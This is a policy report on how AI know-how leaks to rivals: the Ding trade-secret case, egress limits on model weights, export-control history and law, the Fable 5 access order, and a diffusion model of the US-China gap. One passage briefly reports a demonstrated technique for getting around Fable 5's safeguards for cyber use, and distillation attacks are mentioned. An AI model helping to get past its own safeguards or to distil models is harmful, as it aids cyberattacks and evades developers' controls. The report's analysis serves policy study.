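On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, and in September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. The case is the best public record of how AI secrets leave a large company, although most of what Ding copied concerned chips and data centres.

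### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps the graphics chips (GPUs) in its data centres run AI tasks efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, and that series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. He pasted material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. This method evaded the system Google used to monitor transfers out of its network.

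Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

Meanwhile, Ding was working with two start-ups in China without telling Google. By June 2022 Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus a bonus and stock. He spent the following winter in China and attended meetings to raise money for the company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop software for dividing AI work among thousands of chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, agreed to invest in return for a 7% stake. One Zhisuan document cited the team's experience with Google's computing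 platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only after it learned, on about 29 December, that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

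### How much of the theft was algorithmic

The indictment divides the secrets into seven categories. Several concern the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, or the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

| Category | What the documents describe | Kind of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, protocols and internal specifications for the four main components of the TPU | Chip |
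| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Chip and data centre |
| 3 | Software that manages TPUs, lets them communicate and assigns them work | Software for running chips |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Data centre |
| 5 | Software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns them work | Software for running chips |
| 6 | A SmartNIC chip component for fast data transfer | Chip |
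| 7 | Networking software for the SmartNIC | Software for networks |

None of the categories describes a way of training a model, such as an optimiser, a mixture of training data or a reward for reinforcement learning, so in that sense none of the charged theft was algorithmic. Prosecutors did not charge Ding over the other 1,150 or so documents. Those might have included training methods, since his job also gave him access to information about the AI models that ran on Google's machines.

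Categories 3, 5 and 7 come closest, because better software for running chips can have the same effect as a better training method. If a company's chips use only 30% of their capacity because they are often waiting for data, and new software raises that to 45%, 10,000 chips can do work that used to need 15,000. A start-up could have adapted some of the GPU software designs to chips it rented. The TPU designs would have been harder to use, because a Chinese company would also need a factory able to make such an advanced chip, and the United States restricts China's access to the equipment such a factory needs.

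At the trial, government experts testified that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). His lawyers said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The case therefore shows that an employee could take the files from Google, but not that any Chinese developer gained from them.

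### Why the espionage convictions failed

Theft of trade secrets requires proof that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's seven convictions for this crime in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that they did not have to show that China had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. Their evidence included Zhisuan's plans to sell to Chinese state bodies and Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level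 in computing infrastructure.

The jury had considered uploads that ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn or later. Prosecutors tried to rely on Ding's download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but Chhabria said they had never presented this to the jury as a theft. He acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that his ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

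An engineer who takes files before looking for customers may therefore escape an espionage conviction, even if a government would have been one of the customers. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

### Light sentences, and sanctions on the start-up's backers

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered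 no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)).

Courts have been about as lenient in similar cases. Peter Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, consulted stolen secrets while working for a Chinese start-up and received eight months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison For Theft*). Anthony Levandowski, who took Google files on self-driving cars, received 18 months in a case with no Chinese link (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), and President Trump later pardoned him. Both men had pleaded guilty, which usually shortens a sentence. Even so, a year in prison may not deter an engineer who hopes to found a valuable company and expects nobody to notice the copying.

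On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five entities tied to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three others linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It used a 2022 law against significant theft of American trade secrets, so it did not need to prove in court that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. The sanctions block the entities' American property, prohibit almost all transactions with them and bar Americans from making significant investments in them, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Two of the entities are investment funds that MiraclePlus runs in yuan, so they may have little money in the United States to lose. But the sanctions give other Chinese investors a reason to ask founders where their technical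 plans came from. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Other cases since Ding's arrest

On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its models' weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. The reported accusation does not mention a foreign government or company.

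Other recent cases also provide little evidence about Chinese access to training methods. An Israeli citizen who worked in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential material about its Grok models before moving to OpenAI. That suit concerned an AI developer's own technology, but OpenAI is an American rival.

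Prosecutors mostly bring cases in which someone copied files, because copying leaves logs that they can show to a jury. An engineer who remembers a training method and describes it to a new employer leaves no such record. The shortage of cases about algorithms is therefore weak evidence that algorithms are rarely stolen.

### What the law lets an engineer take to a new job

In American law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it is valuable because others don't have it, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents failed all three tests. They told the jury that Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents, and that the documents had little value without the data centres on which Google had spent billions of dollars. One lawyer compared the documents to "a single puzzle piece", according to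 Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

Ding's lawyers had their best evidence on the third test, which required Google's precautions to be reasonable but not necessarily successful. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and some of the documents carried no notice of confidentiality. Google also put its confidentiality label on material that hardly needed it, including a cartoon. Prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, access logs, confidentiality agreements and network limits for employees who travelled to China. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on every count, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

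Ding's lawyers also described the files as personal notes to help him retain what he had learned at Google. If he had kept that knowledge only in his head, the law would not have protected much of it. Courts in the United States do not treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as the employer's property, even when the employee acquired them at work. If they did, an engineer who had spent ten years training language models could hardly take another job in the field, and the employer could claim skills that engineers throughout the industry share.

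The boundary between general skill and a trade secret is hard to draw. An engineer who knows from long experience when a jump in the training error is harmless has a general skill, and may use it at Tencent or anywhere else. If the same engineer remembers an unpublished formula that halves the computing power needed for training, the formula can still be a trade secret, because memorising a secret does not make it public. Knowing that a particular approach failed falls in between. A court might protect detailed results from a failed experiment, but it could hardly order an engineer to recommend a method that they know doesn't work.

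The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets but limits what they can do before a theft occurs. A judge may not forbid someone to take a job, and may restrict their work there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know. The law also allows rivals to discover a method independently or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. DeepSeek probably rediscovered OpenAI's reasoning method, which would not be theft. Whether distillation can count as theft is still disputed.

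### Documents, weights and ideas

A thief who wants to help a foreign developer could take documents, as Ding did, a finished model's weights, or just the idea behind a new method. The table compares the three, assuming 3,000 characters of plain text per page, one byte per weight and an upload speed of 100 megabits per second.

| | Ding's documents | Weights of a trillion-weight model | "Reward only correct final answers" |
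|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 42 megabytes | About 1 terabyte | One sentence |
| Time to send | 3 seconds | 22 hours | The length of a remark |
| Use without the original staff | Moderate: engineers must adapt the designs | High: the model runs on suitable chips | High for a laboratory that can already train strong models |
| Chance of detection | Moderate, and possibly late | High if the company limits outgoing data | Very low |

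Diagrams would make the real documents larger, but still far smaller than the weights. Because the weights are so large, one good way to protect them is to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold them. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy a terabyte, and by then the model would be obsolete. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. A busy service has to set the limit high enough to send customers their answers, and the limit would not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

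Limits on outgoing data cannot protect an idea. The sentence in the table sums up how DeepSeek taught R1 to reason, and hearing it earlier would have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments. Moonshot's main changes to the Muon optimiser would also fit in a sentence. An employee could pass on either secret over dinner, or a hidden microphone could pick it up in a meeting.

However, the company receiving the idea must be able to use it. A new start-up that learned to train a model by rewarding correct answers would still lack a strong base model, thousands of suitable questions and the chips to train on them. Stolen ideas therefore most help companies that are already close behind the leaders, as the top Chinese laboratories are.

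The main way a company can protect an idea is to tell fewer people. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500. Real employees are not equally likely to talk, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a secret open to a large engineering department rarely lasts. A laboratory could give most of its engineers a tested piece of software without explaining the method inside it. Those engineers would then find it harder to repair the software or improve the method, and some might waste chip time repeating experiments another team had already done.

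Most published work on AI security focuses on model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack them and recommends keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. These measures suit a file that must be stored on known machines, but a method also exists in code, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

### The 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft

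Governments have made one notable attempt to close this channel by agreement. On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers, but did not provide for inspections or penalties.

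The pledge still allowed each side to hack the other for military or political intelligence, an exception the United States insisted on because its own agencies do the same. It did not cover bribing employees or planting microphones, and it covered private thieves only if a government knowingly supported them. The clause about intent is especially weak for AI, because a better training method helps both a company selling a chatbot and an army analysing satellite images. A government caught stealing such a method could say it wanted it for defence.

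In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that 72 groups were breaking into about 90% fewer networks than two years earlier. It believed that the groups were based in China or served Chinese interests. In early 2018 American intelligence agencies still described Chinese cyber activity as well below its level before the 2015 agreement.

But some commercial theft never stopped. On 26 September 2015, the day after the announcement, another security company, CrowdStrike, detected an attempted break-in by hackers it linked to the Chinese government. American prosecutors later charged three employees of a Chinese security company with stealing satellite-navigation technology from the American company Trimble that winter, although the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft.

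By late 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had broken its promise. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The pair's group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into the networks of customers in at least a dozen countries. Beijing denied the accusations.

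The agreement alone cannot explain the fall, because FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The United States indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from such theft. FireEye saw the steepest drop that summer, before the summit. The timing suggests that Beijing was responding to the threat of sanctions, though it may also have been preparing for an agreement it intended to keep for a while.

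Changes inside China could also explain the decline. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which would have reduced hacking by officers who sold stolen data on the side. Several of the later American cases involved the Ministry of State Security and its contractors instead of the army, so some of the hacking may have moved to a different agency. The hackers had probably also become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so part of the 90% decline may have been intrusions it missed.

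The threat of sanctions probably did more to reduce hacking than the promise did, and the agreement gave Xi a way to avoid them without admitting anything. That incentive weakened in 2018, when the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods anyway, partly because of technology theft. But some of the hacking had resumed before then, so the trade war cannot be the only reason the agreement failed.

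## American export law and published algorithms, from cryptography to AI

Theft laws and the 2015 pledge cover secrets taken against the owner's wishes. The United States has also tried to stop the spread of algorithms whose inventors wanted to publish them. Between 1977 and 2000, it used export law, secrecy orders and persuasion to keep encryption methods from foreigners, and largely failed. That dispute helped shape the rules that now limit what the government can do about AI research.

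### The campaign against cryptography papers

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line. The next year three MIT researchers designed a practical version called RSA. American law classed encryption as a munition, so anyone who sent technical data about it abroad needed a licence from the State Department.

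In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that its members might break this law by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. He wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA said it had not asked him to. Stanford's lawyers could not promise to protect Hellman's students, so he presented their papers himself at a conference that October. MIT stopped mailing the RSA report to the thousands of Scientific American readers who had requested it, then resumed in December. The warning therefore delayed the report by a few months. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring licences for such research was unconstitutional.

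The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions. In April 1978 the government issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within about six months. The law could not have stopped anyone who published without applying for a patent.

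The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency, which could request changes but not order them. Some authors did, but the system worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers. An outside reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

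Even much stricter secrecy had not prevented independent rediscovery. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, had worked out essentially the same system as RSA. The agency kept his work secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers found the system themselves four years after Cocks did.

### Bernstein's case and the relaxation of 2000

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group.

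*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed. They reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. They concluded that the export licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, and that it gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

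The encryption cases, which EFF now cites as having helped establish that "code is speech", set only limited precedent. The full appeals court's decision to rehear Bernstein's case cancelled the 1999 opinion, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the controls. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules violated it.

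In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a technical review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying officials. By then the old rules had become hard to defend. The State Department had allowed exports of a textbook that contained encryption code but not of a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the rules by printing its code in books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages.

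### What the encryption controls delayed

The controls delayed products more than they delayed knowledge. In the 1990s American companies could generally export encryption only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in August 1995 a French student found the right one for a test message in eight days, using spare computer time at his institute. The 128-bit version sold in the United States had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible keys. Many foreign customers therefore had weak encryption for most of the decade, which an intelligence agency might count as a success.

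Foreign companies also had the published algorithms and could write their own software on ordinary computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A year later the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak, short keys from the old export versions, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

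A follower in AI would have the same access to published methods as one in cryptography, but it could not use them on an ordinary computer. Controls on papers might therefore be more effective in AI if they came with controls on chips, because a follower short of chips could run fewer experiments to rediscover what it could not read.

### The physicists who withheld their fission papers

Nuclear physicists had more success withholding results in 1940, at least for a time, but an earlier attempt had failed. After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published an important measurement in April 1939, which showed that one uncooperative laboratory could defeat the plan.

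The war changed physicists' minds about publishing. In June 1940 the Physical Review published the discovery of element 93, which pointed towards a new way to make bomb material, and British scientists protested against the publication. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. Authors agreed to delay publication, and journals could record when they received a paper so that its author would still get credit. Louis Turner's paper on obtaining atomic energy from the common form of uranium was not published until 1946.

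The agreement probably slowed Germany, though historians disagree about how much. Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor and kept this secret. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water. But the German army also thought purifying graphite would cost too much. Despite the secrecy, in July 1940 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea as Turner.

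In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He inferred from their silence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies later supplied many of the details.

Breit had to persuade a few laboratories and journals, and most of their scientists wanted the same side to win the war. AI has far more authors, and at its leading conference more of them work in China than in the United States. They can also post papers online without an editor. A voluntary agreement would work better among the few frontier laboratories, which already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

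### Published AI research is exempt, but secret methods are not

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technical information as well as goods. The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of the rules. Posting it on a public website is enough. An author may also send an unpublished algorithm or dataset to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted.

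There are two exceptions. The rules still cover some published encryption software, a remnant of the old controls, and they also cover certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could therefore try to write another exception for AI, but it would have to defend that exception in court.

A separate exemption protects fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Research can qualify even if the journal does not accept the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The exemption follows a policy that President Reagan adopted in 1985, under which the government would rely mainly on classification to control federally funded basic research.

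A company loses this exemption when it decides to keep a result to itself. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explains that the result can then become subject to the EAR, and regains the exemption once all restrictions on publishing it have ended. If Google DeepMind holds back a paper for six months for competitive reasons, the method in it is probably subject to the EAR for those six months and exempt again afterwards. American laboratories have become more secretive, so the government can now control the export of their best methods.

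A method can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Commerce keeps a list of controlled technologies, and general methods for training language models are not on it. Unlisted technology usually needs a licence only for certain destinations, recipients or uses. Commerce has restricted AI software before, but very narrowly. In January 2020 it required licences for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, for every country except Canada.

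If Commerce listed a training method, the deemed-export rule would also apply inside American laboratories. The rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* notes that a conversation is enough. Suppose a San Francisco laboratory has a secret, listed method that halves the computing power needed for training. It would need a licence to explain the method to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but not to one with permanent residency.

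American law once defined the release of technology more broadly. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) quotes an older definition that included applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States. That could have covered a researcher who took tacit knowledge home to Beijing. The current definition covers inspection and the exchange of information but no longer mentions experience.

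### The rule on weights and the order against Fable

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration put some model weights on the control list. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the rule exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain weights once a developer has published them.

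The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same BIS rule tightened control of computing power by introducing the new licences for data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies.

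The US government had meanwhile tried a much broader restriction on one company. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that someone could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique demonstrated for getting around them had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

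On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. By 30 June it had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The order lasted at most 18 days. Any use of export law against distillation would depend on whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model. The order raised that legal question, though it was not meant to stop distillation.

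Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. A customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that giving a foreign national in the United States a finished copy of an ordinary program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

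Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument more plausible. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber tool might be an export. This argument could justify blocking certain answers, but it would hardly cover the millions of ordinary programming solutions that Chinese companies have collected from Claude. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the order was lifted a week later, which removed much of the reason for a judge to settle the matter.

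Congress could settle the question instead. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports another House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with sanctions on Chinese laboratories. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

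Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators have also discussed a general power to block unsafe models. That would reverse the administration's stated policy. Its executive order on frontier models rules out mandatory licensing, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

### Sanctioned institutions at NeurIPS

Conferences can exclude foreign researchers even where export law does not require it. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS said they would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from their conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless the rule changed, according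 to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

The organisers soon apologised. NeurIPS (2026) explained that, after a misunderstanding with its lawyers, its handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It replaced the link and said its policy was the same as in earlier years. Institutions on the narrower list of sanctioned parties may still be excluded. The IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days.

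Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). If many Chinese researchers submit elsewhere as a result, counts of the conference's 2026 authors will be a poor guide to where the best researchers work.

Excluding Huawei would have deprived its researchers of recognition and personal contacts, but not of access to papers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in an interview with Welch and Schneider (2023), in *AI's Regulatory Future*, saying that researchers anywhere with the necessary skills, data and computing power can reproduce a result as soon as the paper is online. American researchers would also have seen less of Huawei's work.

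### Which channels American law can reach

The government has most power over things that companies already keep secret, and least over things they publish.

| Channel | What the US government can do now | What a stricter control would need |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and public code | Classify research that it funds; ask authors to hold back | A new exception to the publication rule, and victory in a First Amendment case |
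| Open weights | Very little once a developer has posted them | A new rule or law, and probably a First Amendment case |
| Closed weights and secret methods | Add them to the control list | A Commerce regulation, but probably no new law |
| Model outputs | Sanction the companies that collect them; order a cut-off on doubtful authority | A law that treats remote access as an export |
| People | Refuse visas; require licences to share listed technology | For training methods, a new entry on the control list |
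| Theft | Prosecute and impose sanctions | No new law, but earlier detection |

None of these powers can keep a Chinese paper out of American hands or stop DeepSeek from publishing one.

A ban on AI papers would face the hardest constitutional test. The government came closest to winning a case for blocking publication in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a special law about nuclear weapons and argued that publication could lead to nuclear war. It dropped the case after about six months because a newspaper had printed similar information. An article about a more efficient optimiser would be much harder to present as an immediate danger, since most uses of the optimiser would be harmless.

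The government might have a stronger case for restricting open weights. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people learn by reading source code, and they limited their opinion to source code. Nobody can read a trillion weights like that. Weights are more like a finished program, or a file that a machine can use to make a gun. EFF argues that the same free-speech concerns apply to AI models, and researchers do study open weights to understand how models work. But a court could accept a limit on a dangerous model's weights while leaving its developer free to publish a paper about the method.

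Such a limit would have to apply before release. In 2013 the State Department ordered the American group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

Controlling secret methods would be legally easier but could hurt American laboratories. Many of their Chinese researchers lack permanent residency and would need licences to keep working on a listed method. The laboratories would have to divide teams by nationality while waiting for those licences. They could avoid the licences by publishing the method, which the government would want to prevent.

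## How much closing a channel changes the gap: a model with numbers

American law can restrict some channels much more effectively than others, but a restriction is worthwhile only if it changes the gap between the two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an equation for estimating that change. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development, which required working out how fast a follower would catch up with a leader that stopped.

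### The diffusion equation

The model places both countries on one scale of capability. At 0, AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 they surpass human scientists in every field. If F is the leader's position and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a_B and grows with the follower's research capacity, which doubles every year in Gan's calibration. The function φ represents how much AI models help researchers, and rises tenfold between 0 and 1. The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap, so a follower learns more the further behind it is. The single number δ covers every channel, from papers to theft.

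Nobody can observe δ directly, so Gan inferred it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Its set of policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan used six months for the lead and 12 months for the catch-up time. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would cover a six-month lead in six months. It would need twice as long only if much of its progress came from the leader and that share shrank as the gap closed. Both figures fit the model only if δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

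That share depends heavily on the two judgments. In a version with constant speeds, Gan finds that a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months, but 58% if it is eight. No one has been able to check the 12-month estimate, because the United States has never stopped. The 81% looks high for China today. It implies that the follower's own research achieves only as much as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's work on reasoning or Moonshot's on Muon. However, the calibration describes a future period in which AI already does much of the engineering.

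Gan also calculated how long the follower would need if it were weaker in one respect when the leader stopped.

| Change to the follower | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 |
| δ is half as large | 14.9 |

Halving δ gives the leader almost three more months. This does not show that secrecy is a better policy than chip controls, because Gan did not model what either would cost, and halving δ is a bigger change than slowing research by a quarter. In the constant-speed version, cutting either δ or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

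### Where the gap settles in a race

A simpler version of the equation shows what happens when neither side stops. The numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates. Both sides now research at constant speeds, and the unit of capability is one month of the leader's progress. The leader's speed v is therefore 1.0, and the follower's own research has a speed a of 0.6. The gap G changes at the rate

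dG/dt = v − a − δG

The gap stops changing when the follower learns exactly enough each month to make up for its slower research, which happens at

G* = (v − a)/δ

If δ is 0.10, the gap settles at 0.4/0.10, or four months of the leader's progress. Each month the follower then gains 0.6 months of progress from its own research and 0.4 from diffusion, so it moves as fast as the leader. If δ is 0.05, the gap settles at eight months. Without any diffusion, it would grow by 0.4 months every month. The Chinese lag has neither vanished nor kept growing since 2023, which is compatible with a gap that settles, but also with other explanations.

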